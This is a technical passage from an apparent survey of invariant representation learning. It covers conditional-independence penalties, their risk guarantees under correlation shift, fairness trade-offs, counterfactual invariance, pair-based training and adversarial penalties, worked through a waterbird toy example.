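They also chose λ and the remaining settings for every method on validation data that resembled the test data. This treats the methods equally, but someone preparing for an unknown shift has no such data, and none of these checks removes that advantage. A badly chosen λ is likely to do much less damage when the constraint is right, however. On small NORB, accuracy with the constraint f ⊥ Z | E fell below 40% as λ rose from 1 to 100, while accuracy with f ⊥ Z | (Y, E) stayed roughly level. Similarly, in the toy problem the marginal penalty favours C only within a narrow range of λ, while the conditional penalty favours it at any value above 0.1.

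## What the constraint guarantees under shift, and its cost

If a classifier satisfies the conditional constraint in the training data, its expected loss stays the same when only the association between nuisance and label changes. This is the main justification for the penalty, and the proof takes four steps.

### Why the risk stays the same

The distributions in the first section's family have the form P_e(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) · P_e(Z | Y) · P(X | Y, Z). Suppose a classifier satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y in training, and let q(f | y) be the distribution of its predictions among training examples with label y.

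1. By the constraint, the predictions for training examples with label y have the distribution q(f | y) at every nuisance value z.
2. The same is true in every environment e, so P_e(f | y, z) = q(f | y). The prediction is a fixed function of X, and P(X | Y, Z) does not change. This step also needs the training data to contain every combination of label and nuisance value that occurs in e.
3. Averaging over the nuisance gives P_e(f | y) = Σ_z q(f | y) · P_e(z | y) = q(f | y), because the probabilities P_e(z | y) sum to 1.
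4. The risk is R_e = Σ_y P(y) · Σ_f q(f | y) · ℓ(f, y), where ℓ is the loss. If P(Y) is fixed, nothing on the right depends on e.

The part that varies, P_e(Z | Y), drops out at step 3, so the rule that follows C in the toy problem has the same 20% error no matter how often the background matches the bird.

The proof uses neither C nor a causal graph, so the guarantee also covers a classifier that uses the background but still satisfies the constraint. The graph matters because it determines whether a good classifier can satisfy the constraint. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* concludes that enforcing the constraint on the training distribution is enough. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) gives much the same derivation for datasets pooled from several sources, with the source as the nuisance.

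### When an assumption fails

Suppose first that P(Y) changes. Steps 1 to 3 still hold, so the error rate for each label stays the same, but the overall error, which weights these rates by how common each label is, can change. A rule that is wrong on 10% of waterbirds and 30% of landbirds has an error of 20% when the labels are balanced and 28% when 90% of the birds are landbirds. The rule that follows C errs equally often on both labels, so its error stays at 20%, but when 90% of the birds are waterbirds, always answering "waterbird" does better, with an error of 10%.

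Someone who knows the new proportions can calculate the new risk. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that this works even for classifiers that violate the constraint. The error rate for each combination of label and group stays the same, so the new risk is the average of these rates weighted by the new proportions, which one can estimate from unlabelled data. In the toy problem, this calculation correctly predicts a 90% error for the rule that follows B when only 10% of backgrounds match. The constraint is for cases where nobody knows the new proportions at training time.

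Step 2 fails if the nuisance starts to alter inputs in a new way. Suppose the water in a new place is muddy and hides the birds' feet, so C is right only half the time on water. The rule that follows C then has an error of 50% on water and 20% on land, or 35% overall if half the images show water. No one could have learned this from the training data. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) works out how errors grow in linear causal models when some variables shift by an amount t. If the chosen features d-separate the label from the shift, the risk does not change. For almost all such models, the risk of any other set of features grows with t², because the average prediction error moves in proportion to t.

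The distribution of the causal feature can also change. *GRIT* (2025) decomposes risk under shift into the original risk, a term for changes in the stable features, and a term for changes in the unstable ones. A predictor that uses only stable features eliminates the third term but not the second. For example, it could do worse in a place where the birds are harder to tell apart.

Step 2 also fails when the nuisance takes a value that did not appear in training, such as snow. In Mahajan and colleagues' counterexample, the classifier satisfied the constraint at both training offsets but lost accuracy at an unseen one.

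### When the best invariant predictor stays the best

A classifier that gives every image the same answer satisfies both the marginal and the conditional constraint, and its risk stays constant as long as P(Y) is fixed. Constant risk is therefore of little use unless the risk is also low. Veitch and colleagues prove two theorems about which invariant predictor to choose and how good it is.

They call two distributions causally compatible if both follow the same causal graph and have the same P(Y), and differ only in the distribution of a confounder or in how the examples were selected. Among all counterfactually invariant predictors, take the one with the lowest training risk, measured by squared error or cross-entropy. Their Theorem 4.2 shows that it also has the lowest risk of any invariant predictor on every causally compatible distribution, in each of these cases:

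- The label causes the input.
- The input causes the label, selection but not confounding links the label to the nuisance, and the association is purely spurious.
- The input causes the label, confounding but not selection links the label to the nuisance, the association is purely spurious, and the effects of C and the confounder U on the label add up: Y = g(C) + h(U) + noise.

When the label causes the input, an invariant predictor can use only C, and the best such predictor is E[Y | C]. By Bayes' theorem, this expectation is determined by P(C | Y) and P(Y), which are the same on all compatible distributions. In the toy problem, this predictor gives an 80% probability of a waterbird when C = 1 and 20% when C = 0, wherever the photographs come from.

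The additive condition is needed because a confounder might otherwise change how C relates to the label. Suppose book buyers find only detailed reviews helpful and clothes buyers only short ones, book reviews are positive and clothes reviews negative, and half of the reviews in each category are detailed. A classifier that predicts "helpful" only for detailed reviews is right 90% of the time if 90% of reviews are about books, but 10% of the time if 10% are. Half of all reviews are helpful in both cases. The classifier also satisfies the marginal constraint in both, because that constraint only requires it to give each answer equally often in every nuisance group, regardless of how often the answers are right.

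By Theorem 4.4, the best invariant predictor has the smallest worst-case risk of all predictors, including those that use the nuisance, if the conditions of Theorem 4.2 and two further conditions hold. Worst-case risk is the highest risk on any causally compatible distribution. First, the association must be purely spurious, so that features affected by both the label and the nuisance add no information about the label once C and Z are known. Second, the groups must overlap, so that every nuisance value in the training data occurs with at least two labels. In general, the best invariant predictor does not minimise worst-case risk.

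The proof starts with any predictor that beats the invariant one. We find the combinations of label and nuisance on which that predictor does better, then select data with the same nuisance values but other labels, where it does worse. Without overlap, such data might not exist.

A shorter argument for the birds uses the balanced distribution P°, under which the background carries no information about the bird. No rule can have an error below 20% under P°, which is the error of the rule that follows C. P° belongs to the family, so every rule's worst-case error is at least 20%, and the rule that follows C never exceeds that. Makar and colleagues prove more generally for the bird graph that if the input determines C exactly, the best predictor under P° uses only C and is also the best risk-invariant predictor.

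### A useful feature that the constraint discards

When the association is not purely spurious, invariance can rule out a feature that would help everywhere. Veitch and colleagues give an example in which the input equals 1 only if both the label and the nuisance equal 1. The best invariant predictor is a constant, even though an input of 1 proves that the label is 1.

In the bird problem, such a feature could be the wake of a swimming bird. Suppose that every waterbird on water leaves a visible wake and that nothing else does. A rule that answers "waterbird" if it sees a wake or if C = 1 has these errors:

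| Rule | Background matches in 90% | In 50% | In 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow C | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Follow C or the wake | 11% | 15% | 19% |

The second rule is better wherever any waterbirds appear on water, but it violates the conditional constraint because it identifies all waterbirds on water and only 80% of those on land. Its risk also varies across the family, so requiring equal risk means giving up the improvement. Whether to do so depends on the application, and Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide which associations count as spurious. Equal treatment may be the aim in itself if Z is a protected attribute, but discarding the wake is a mistake if the aim is only to identify birds.

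### Approximate independence

A penalty usually reduces dependence without removing it. To see how much risk the remainder can add, compare a target distribution with P°. For each label y, let d_y be the expected loss on land minus the expected loss on water. Let β_y be the share of label-y images that show land in the target, minus the same share under P°. Then

R_target − R° = Σ_y P(y) · β_y · d_y.

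The conditional constraint makes every d_y zero. For the rule that follows B, each d_y is either 1 or −1, and in the training data each β_y is either 0.4 or −0.4. Its training error is therefore 0.4 below the balanced value of 0.5, and its error rises to 0.4 above that value when the association reverses. If a classifier's error differed by at most 5 percentage points between backgrounds within each label, no correlation shift could raise its error more than 5 points above the balanced value.

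Makar and colleagues prove a related bound for representations. They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference between the averages that any function in a chosen class takes on two distributions. If the MMD between the representations of land and water images is at most τ under P°, then

R_target ≤ R° + 2τ.

Each of the two labels contributes at most τ, because P(y)·|d_y| is at most τ and |β_y| is at most 1. The bound assumes that the representation determines the label exactly and that the function class contains the product of the label and the loss. Together, these assumptions let the MMD detect a difference that affects only one label.

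Exact determination is a strong assumption, and the bound can fail without it. For example, suppose a rule follows C on water and contradicts it on land. Under P° it outputs "waterbird" for half the images on each background, so τ is zero if the rule's output is taken as the representation. Its error is 50% under P° but would be 80% if every image showed land. τ is also defined on the balanced distribution, so estimating it from correlated training data requires importance weights.

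### The cost of marginal independence

Imposing the marginal constraint on correlated data can force errors however good the model is. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound for a binary label and a binary nuisance. If f(X) ⊥ Z, then

Err(Z = 0) + Err(Z = 1) ≥ |P(Y = 1 | Z = 0) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 1)|.

The right-hand side is the difference between the two groups' base rates, where a group's base rate is its share of positive labels. Within a group, the share of positive predictions can differ from the base rate by at most the group's error rate. Independence makes the share of positive predictions the same in both groups, so the two error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates.

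In the toy problem, 90% of the birds on water and 10% of those on land are waterbirds, so under the marginal constraint the error rates on the two backgrounds must add up to at least 0.8. Half the images show each background, so the average error is at least 0.4 and accuracy is at most 60%. This limit applies even to a model that could recognise every bird, whereas the previous section's limit of 57% applies to rules that see only B and C. To satisfy the constraint, such a model would have to mislabel some birds it could classify correctly. The conditional constraint doesn't force these errors, since a perfect classifier always satisfies it. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) also argues against the marginal constraint for this reason, and discusses accuracy parity (equal error rates in both groups) as an alternative that allows a perfect predictor.

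Zhao and Gordon also prove a version for approximate independence that subtracts the remaining gap in positive predictions from the right-hand side. They trained networks on the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000. In the dataset, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. They used an adversarial penalty to make gender harder to predict from the features.

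| Weight of the penalty | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Raising the penalty weight to 5 removed most of the gap and added less than one percentage point of error. Raising it further to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and barely changed the gap. The theorem doesn't explain this second increase in error. With a gap of 0.028, it requires the group errors to sum to at least 0.169, and they already summed to 0.275 without any penalty. The heavy penalty probably damaged useful features more than independence required.

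### Matching a source and a target

Domain adaptation methods often impose a similar constraint, φ ⊥ E, on a labelled source dataset and an unlabelled target dataset, while minimising the source error. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that this can fail completely. In their example, the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. A classifier that answers 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is therefore always correct on both datasets. Adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs makes the two distributions identical, but the label is then 1 in the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Any classifier that uses these aligned inputs has source and target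 errors that add up to 1.

This representation violates φ ⊥ E | Y, but the method can't check this because it has no target labels. A penalty that uses a recorded nuisance avoids this problem because it compares labelled training examples.

When the mix of labels differs between source and target, Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound:

ε_source + ε_target ≥ ½ · (d(Y_source, Y_target) − d(φ_source, φ_target))².

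Here ε is the error and d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound applies when the labels differ by at least as much as the representations. If half the birds in the source and 90% of those in the target are waterbirds, and the representations match exactly, the source and target errors must add up to at least 0.07. Zhao and Gordon's argument, with the environment in place of the nuisance, raises this minimum to 0.4. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that matching representations while minimising source error is fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ.

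Zhao and colleagues also trained an adversarial method to transfer between three collections of digit images with different label distributions. In four transfer tasks, accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This fits the theory, but the collections differ in more than their label distributions.

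Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, varied the label mix by using handwritten digits as the source and removing more and more digit classes from the target. The adversarial method did steadily worse as the mixes diverged, although the source still covered everything in the target and plain training should have worked well. A new classifier fitted to target labels on the same learned representation did almost as well as a model trained fully on those labels. The representation had therefore kept the information about the digits, and the original classifier's errors came mainly from poor alignment between source and target classes.

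Johansson and colleagues argue that exact matching is stricter than necessary. If the relation between input and label is stable, the source only needs adequate data wherever the target has any, a condition they call sufficient support. Without it, matching may not identify the right feature. In one of their examples, the label depends only on the sign of x₂, and the signs of x₁ and x₂ always differ in the source but always agree in the target. Either coordinate, kept alone, has the same distribution in both datasets and allows perfect accuracy in the source. In the target, a classifier that uses x₂ is always right, while one that uses x₁ is always wrong. A learner with only labelled source data and unlabelled target data cannot tell which coordinate to keep. The same problem arises in the bird example if the background always matches in training and never matches afterwards, which is why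 the guarantees above require overlap.

They also bound the target risk by the sum of a reweighted source risk, a term for poorly covered regions, and a term for information that the representation discards. Nobody can estimate the last term without target labels. They suggest limiting it by requiring that one can approximately reconstruct the input from the representation.

### The trade-off between accuracy and invariance

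Between plain training and exact independence lies a range of compromises. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2022), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, define the best available compromise as the minimum of

(1 − λ) · prediction loss + λ · dependence between φ and Z,

for each λ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. They note that full marginal independence necessarily worsens prediction when the label and nuisance are clearly dependent. Earlier work mostly put bounds on this cost. They derive a near-optimal curve in closed form for kernel-based representations, assuming that low-dimensional projections of the data are roughly normal.

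How much the constraint appears to hurt performance depends on the distribution used to measure it. In the toy problem, a classifier could follow B for a random share of images and C for the rest. The gap within each label then equals that share.

| Share that follows B | Training error | Balanced error | Reversed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 35% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

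Full invariance lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on the training distribution but does not lower it on the balanced distribution. The marginal constraint doesn't lower accuracy on the balanced distribution either, because the base rates there are equal. It does lower accuracy on correlated data. Makar and colleagues prove for linear models that a tight enough limit on marginal dependence excludes the best risk-invariant predictor, as it does in the toy problem.

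With real data, it can be hard to tell whether a loss of accuracy comes from the constraint or the training method. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) makes this easier by computing the best possible trade-off curve from ordinary classifiers, without training a constrained representation. For the conditional constraint, *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) finds that the loss of accuracy varies by dataset. It was small and fairly steady on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, but on Bank, removing the last small amount of dependence reduced accuracy much more.

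## Independence on average and invariance for single inputs

The guarantee under correlation shift concerns error rates over many images. A classifier can meet it and still change its answer when the same bird appears on a different background. For example, we can add a second bird feature, read from the bill, to the toy problem. Like the feature read from the feet, it agrees with the label in 80% of cases, and among birds of one kind its errors are independent of the feet and the background. A rule that uses the feet on water and the bill on land answers "waterbird" for 80% of waterbirds and 20% of landbirds on either background, so it satisfies the conditional constraint exactly. Its error is 20% however often the background matches the bird, and no rule that ignores the background does better. But the feet and the bill disagree in 32% of images, and moving any of those birds to the other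 background changes the answer.

### Counterfactual invariance

To say what this rule lacks, we need a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Write X(z) for the input that would have arisen if the nuisance had taken the value z and every noise term had stayed the same. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if, with probability 1,

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all nuisance values z and z′.

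In the bird example, X(water) and X(land) show the same bird against two scenes. For a classifier with two possible answers, the flip rate is the share of inputs for which the prediction differs between the two scenes. It is zero for the rule that follows the feet and 32% for the rule that switches.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that invariance implies an independence. Let S be a valid adjustment set, meaning variables that close every non-causal path between the nuisance and the prediction without blocking or distorting the causal ones. Then

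P(f(X) | s, z) = P(f(X(z)) | s, z) = P(f(X(z′)) | s, z) = P(f(X(z′)) | s, z′) = P(f(X) | s, z′).

The first and last steps hold because the input we observe when Z = z is X(z). The second step follows from invariance, and the third holds because S is a valid adjustment set. The label alone is a valid adjustment set in the bird graph, and the empty set is valid in the confounded review example, so the lemma recovers the conditional and marginal constraints that Veitch and colleagues derived case by case.

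### Independence without invariance

Independence on average does not imply invariance for single inputs, as Fawkes and Evans show with an exclusive-or. Let Z and an unrelated variable U be two fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and let the output be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The output is 1 half the time whatever Z is, so it is independent of Z. Yet changing Z while U stays fixed always flips the output. In the bird problem, U could be the direction in which the bird faces. A classifier that labels birds "waterbird" if they face left on water or right on land is useless, but it satisfies both the marginal and the conditional constraint.

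Data on nuisance values and outputs can't reveal such behaviour. A binary output can respond to a binary nuisance in only four ways, and the data fix only some sums of their shares. Suppose a classifier answers "landbird" for 20% of waterbirds on each background. All three columns below fit that observation:

| Response of a waterbird image to its background | No flips | Switching rule | Most flips possible |
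|---|---|---|---|
| "Waterbird" on both | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| "Landbird" on both | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| "Waterbird" only on water | 0% | 16% | 20% |
| "Waterbird" only on land | 0% | 16% | 20% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 32% | 40% |

Accuracy does limit the flip rate in the bird problem. With two labels, a flipped answer must be wrong on one of the two backgrounds, so a classifier that satisfies the conditional constraint has a flip rate of at most twice its error. Independence alone sets no limit, because if the output is 1 half the time at both nuisance values, the flip rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Fawkes and Evans conclude that no set of independences bounds it. They also show that among discrete causal models satisfying the relevant independences, the counterfactually invariant ones have measure zero. Roughly, a model drawn at random from that set would have no chance of being invariant.

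Their last result is that, in almost all discrete causal models, a function is invariant only if it uses no variables that Z affects. If Z affects every input, only constant functions are invariant. This restriction does no harm in the toy problem, where the background doesn't affect the feet. It is more serious in fairness, because sex or race plausibly affects most of what an institution records about a person.

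However, "almost all" refers to models drawn at random, and real data may have more structure. In an exception that Fawkes and Evans give, X is 0 or 1 when Z = 0, and 2 or 3 when Z = 1, so X depends on Z, but whether X is even does not. Similarly, in the example from Puli and colleagues, adding the two inputs cancels the nuisance, although the variables there are continuous and so outside the theorem. Such cancellations require the mechanism to have exactly the right form, and a learner has to know or guess that it does.

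### Average risk and individual fairness

The guarantee for average risk still holds, including for the switching rule. The objection matters when the aim concerns single inputs. For example, a perturbation test changes a detail such as an actor's name in a film review and checks that the predicted sentiment stays the same. Counterfactual fairness also concerns single inputs, because it is a condition on the decision about each individual.

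The difference has caused a dispute in the fairness literature. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair by a trivial modification. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) replied that the first claim holds only in a special case and that the second is wrong.

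Silva's counterexample is a predictor that standardises a measurement X within each group A:

score = (X − μ_A) / σ_A.

If X is normally distributed in each group, the scores have the same distribution in both, so demographic parity holds. The score that a person with score s would have as a member of the other group depends on ρ, the correlation between the measurements that the same person would have in the two groups. If these measurements are jointly normal, the counterfactual score is normal with mean ρs and variance 1 − ρ². The person therefore keeps the score s if ρ = 1, while even a top scorer's expected score would be only average if ρ = 0. Nobody observes one person in both groups, so no experiment can determine ρ.

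Arguments from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness therefore need an assumption about what stays fixed when the group changes. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which introduced the concept, considers the equation X = αA + e, where a person keeps the same e in either group. We can then compute e from A and X, and a predictor based on e also satisfies demographic parity. But Silva points out that no experiment could distinguish such a model from one in which each person has a different noise term for each group. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) instead draws new noise for the counterfactual, because it treats noise as passing disturbances, such as a neighbour distracting a pupil from homework. Under its causal model, counterfactual fairness reduces to demographic parity among people with the same value of a computed variable. This condition is much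 easier to work with, but it no longer compares a person with themselves under the same noise.

Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2022) proposes a conditional independence that is sufficient for counterfactual invariance, which seems to contradict the results above. Fawkes and Evans associate that work with a weaker, distributional definition, which requires the output to have the same distribution under z and z′ but not the same value for each input. The exclusive-or satisfies this weaker definition. When the conditioning variables form a valid adjustment set, the weaker invariance is equivalent to the conditional independence. *DISCO* (2025) similarly proves that, under its assumed causal graph, the conditional constraint removes indirect and spurious effects on the prediction. Those effects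 are differences between probabilities, so they can also be zero while predictions for individual inputs change.

### What the penalties do to single predictions

The theorems don't establish whether networks trained with a penalty behave like the exclusive-or. Veitch and colleagues tested this on anti-causal review data, adding an artificial nuisance so that they could produce an exact counterfactual for each text. With the conditional penalty, changing the nuisance flipped only 1.4% of predicted labels, compared with 2.8% for the best marginal penalty. So the penalty can bring a network close to individual invariance, though this is not guaranteed. A likely reason is that ignoring the nuisance is simpler to learn than using it in ways that cancel out.

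On natural anti-causal reviews, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to perturbation. The toy problem shows how this can happen, since its marginal constraint excludes the rule that follows C but allows one whose every answer depends on the background. The result on natural reviews is less clear-cut than the synthetic one because the perturbed reviews are only approximate counterfactuals.

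### Training on pairs

A more direct approach is to collect k pairs of inputs (x_j, x′_j) that differ only in the nuisance, and minimise

average loss + (λ/k) · Σ_j (f(x_j) − f(x′_j))².

This penalty is positive for both the exclusive-or and the switching rule if the pairs include birds on which their predictions flip. The matching penalty of Mahajan and colleagues applies the same idea to representations. Both penalties require someone to photograph, edit or generate the pairs.

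Fairly few pairs may be enough. In *Invariance Pair Guidance*, Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025) alternate two updates. The first trains the classifier so that each internal feature contributes the same evidence for each class on both inputs in a pair. The second is an ordinary training step, which they shorten whenever too many pairs receive conflicting answers. On a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird matches its background, plain training had a worst-group accuracy of 37.9%. The new method reached 83.9% with 40 pairs, 86.3% with 124 and 87.0% with 1,208.

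The pairs supply the combinations of bird and background that an independence penalty would need but this training set lacks. The best competing method reached 56.7% without pairs, so part of the gap comes from the extra information in the pairs. Training with pairs took about three times as much computation as plain training. Smaller batches of pairs reduced this to about 1.5 times, with comparable accuracy.

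Pairs are harder to make when the nuisance is entangled with the feature of interest. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, which is associated with gender. Surner and colleagues used an image-editing model to change the person's gender while keeping the hair colour. Using 1,208 pairs raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 74.7% but lowered average accuracy from 94.9% to 90.8%. Group DRO, a method that uses group labels to minimise the worst group's loss, reached 88.9% on the worst group. The edits tended to change hairstyle along with gender, and edited portraits also differ from photographs in other ways, so a penalty on such pairs discourages the network from using those features too.

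*GRIT* analyses this problem for a linear score with weights w on fixed features. If δ_j is the difference between the features of pair j, the penalty equals λ · wᵀΣw, where Σ is the average of δ_jδ_jᵀ. It therefore penalises every direction in which pair members differ, including directions of pure noise. A large λ suppresses useful features, while a small one leaves some reliance on the nuisance. The proposed alternative has four steps:

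1. Compute the feature differences for all pairs.
2. Find the r directions in which they vary most.
3. Remove those directions from the features of every example.
4. Train a classifier on what remains.

Small differences in other directions then have no effect. The choice of r still matters, because removing too few directions leaves some of the nuisance in place and removing too many deletes useful information.

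The experiments used CLIP features, with 256 pairs of recoloured digits and 240 pairs of images showing a bird on both backgrounds. The figures are accuracy on digits with the colour association reversed and worst-group accuracy on birds.

| Dataset and training method | No pairs | Penalty on pairs | GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, plain training | 17.0% | 57.2% | 67.9% |
| Digits, Group DRO | 30.9% | 61.5% | 68.0% |
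| Waterbirds, plain training | 52.7% | 66.8% | 70.1% |
| Waterbirds, Group DRO | 79.8% | 81.7% | 81.9% |

Across eight training methods and two datasets, *GRIT* did better than the penalty in 15 of 16 cases, though on Waterbirds with Group DRO the difference was within the margin of error. On Waterbirds, Group DRO without pairs beat plain training with pairs. Group labels may help more than a few hundred pairs when every combination occurs in the training data.

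Even clean pairs help less, and can reduce accuracy on some data, if they vary only one of several nuisances. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car. With no pairs, worst-group accuracy was 20.4%. With 256 pairs, *GRIT* raised it to 56.7% when the pairs varied only the background, 43.8% when they varied only the object, and 71.9% when half varied the background and half varied the object. Background pairs alone also reduced accuracy from 76.0% to 68.4% on data where only the object's association with car type had changed, presumably because the classifier relied more on the object once it could no longer use the background.

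### Generated counterfactuals as a test

Pairs can also be used to test a finished classifier. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays. They used an image generator built on a causal model to produce 16 versions of each X-ray, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages. They then computed the average loss over these versions and the share that changed the diagnosis.

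To test whether the measures detect known biases, they trained classifiers on data from which they had removed up to 95% of the diseased men and healthy women. On a test set balanced by sex and age, ordinary loss was almost the same for the unmodified classifier (0.444) and the most sex-biased one (0.443), so it did not detect the bias, but the average loss over generated versions rose from 0.594 to 0.699.

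The flip rate separated the classifiers less clearly. When the classifiers were trained on one X-ray collection and tested on another, it was 14.3% for the unmodified classifier, 15.8% for the most sex-biased and 17.4% for the most age-biased. The unmodified classifier may be that sensitive to age and sex, or the generator may also be altering signs of disease. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend validating the generator separately, but there is no real X-ray of the same patient as the other sex to compare its output with.

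## Adversarial penalties

An adversarial penalty uses a second network, the adversary, to measure dependence. We train the adversary to predict Z from the classifier's output or representation, and the penalty grows as its predictions improve. Training therefore pushes the classifier towards outputs or representations from which the adversary cannot predict Z.

### The objective and one training step

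Write r(z | f(x), y) for the probability that the adversary gives to nuisance value z when it sees the prediction and the label. There are two losses:

- L_f, the average of −log f(y | x), is the classifier's ordinary prediction loss.
- L_r, the average of −log r(z | f(x), y), is the adversary's loss.

Training looks for the solution of

min over f, max over r: L_f − λ · L_r.

The adversary appears only in L_r, so maximising over r means making L_r as small as possible. The classifier has to keep L_f small and L_r large. Louppe and colleagues alternate between the two networks. With the label as an extra input to the adversary, one training step is:

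```
repeat K times:
    draw a batch of (x, y, z)
    with f fixed, update r to lower the mean of
        -log r(z | f(x), y)

draw a batch of (x, y, z)
with r fixed, update f to lower the mean of
    -log f(y | x) + λ · log r(z | f(x), y)
```

The inner loop lets the adversary adapt to the classifier each time the classifier changes. Louppe and colleagues do not prove that the procedure converges when K is finite.

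Their adversary receives only the classifier's output, which for two labels is a single number. Many other methods attach the adversary to the representation φ(X) instead. If φ(X) is independent of Z given Y, so is every prediction computed from it. But φ(X) may have hundreds of dimensions in which information about Z can remain.

### Gradient reversal

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) replaced the alternation with a single backward pass. Its domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has a feature extractor whose output feeds both a label predictor and an adversary. A gradient reversal layer sits between the extractor and the adversary. It copies its input in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass. In the first version of the method, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the layer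 also multiplies the gradient by λ.

One can then minimise the sum of the two losses with any standard optimiser. The adversary's weights lie after the layer, so they receive the normal gradient and the adversary improves. The extractor's weights lie before it, so they move in the direction that makes the adversary worse. The adversary's loss must enter the sum with a plus sign, because the layer already supplies the minus. (Ganin and colleagues print a minus in this version of their objective, which contradicts their own update rules and would swap the two roles.)

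In DANN the nuisance is the domain, so the penalty enforces φ ⊥ E. The adversary predicts whether an input comes from the labelled source data or the unlabelled target data. DANN is motivated by an older bound on the target error, which has three terms: the source error, a measure of how well a classifier can distinguish the two domains, and the error of the best single classifier for both domains. One can estimate the second term as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error of a trained domain classifier. This estimate is 0 if the domain classifier performs at chance and 2 if it is perfect. DANN can fail, as in the example by Zhao and colleagues, because minimising the first two terms does not keep the third small.

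### Making the adversary conditional

An adversary that receives only the prediction enforces the marginal constraint, which in the toy problem penalises the rule that follows C. Giving the adversary Y as a second input removes this penalty. Among waterbirds, for example, its best guess is then always "water".

*Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) uses a separate adversary for each class, trained only on examples with that label. This conditional version of DANN is called CDANN. It conditions on the class because, as explained earlier, the object usually causes the image in image recognition.

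Class-specific adversaries can overfit when a class has few examples. Li and colleagues therefore add one adversary trained on all classes, with each example weighted by 1 / (L · P(y | domain)), where L is the number of classes. With backgrounds as domains, landbirds on water get a weight of 5 and waterbirds on water a weight of 0.56, so both kinds count equally on each background and C passes the test. This term alone would not be enough, because a rule that follows C on water and contradicts it on land also passes. After weighting, that rule gives each answer half the time on both backgrounds. The class-specific adversaries detect it easily.

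### Continuous nuisances

A nuisance such as a detector's calibration is continuous, so a classifier over a few categories does not work as the adversary. Louppe and colleagues have the adversary output a probability density instead. In their example, its 15 outputs are the means, widths and weights of five Gaussian curves, whose weighted sum is the predicted density of Z.

They tested this on two classes of points in the plane. Z followed a standard normal distribution and moved the centre of one class up or down. After plain training, the distribution of the classifier's scores clearly changed with Z. During adversarial training, the classifier first became less accurate, then recovered part of the lost accuracy, while the adversary's loss approached 1.419. This is the entropy of Z, the lowest expected loss an adversary can reach without information about the individual example. No classifier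 could be both optimal and independent of Z in this example, because Z moves the best decision boundary.

In the physics example, the classifier separates particle jets produced by W bosons from ordinary jets. The nuisance is pileup, which is other collisions recorded by the detector at the same time. Physicists care less about accuracy than about statistical significance, the strength of the evidence for a new particle after accounting for uncertainty about the nuisance. Setting λ = 10 reduced the classifier's accuracy but increased the significance. The conditional version can also be applied to only some labels by restricting L_r to examples with those labels.

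### What an optimal adversary computes

Suppose the classifier is fixed and the adversary is flexible enough to output any distribution. Take all examples with the same prediction f and label y, and let p(z) be the true distribution of the nuisance among them. The adversary's average loss on these examples is

−Σ_z p(z) log r(z) = −Σ_z p(z) log p(z) + Σ_z p(z) log [p(z) / r(z)].

The first term on the right is the entropy of the nuisance in this group. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to r, which is never negative and is zero only when r = p. The best adversary therefore outputs the true distribution, and its loss, averaged over all groups, is the conditional entropy H(Z | f, Y). Conditional mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from learning f, or I(f; Z | Y) = H(Z | Y) − H(Z | f, Y). Substituting gives

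L_f − λ · H(Z | f, Y) = L_f + λ · I(f; Z | Y) − λ · H(Z | Y).

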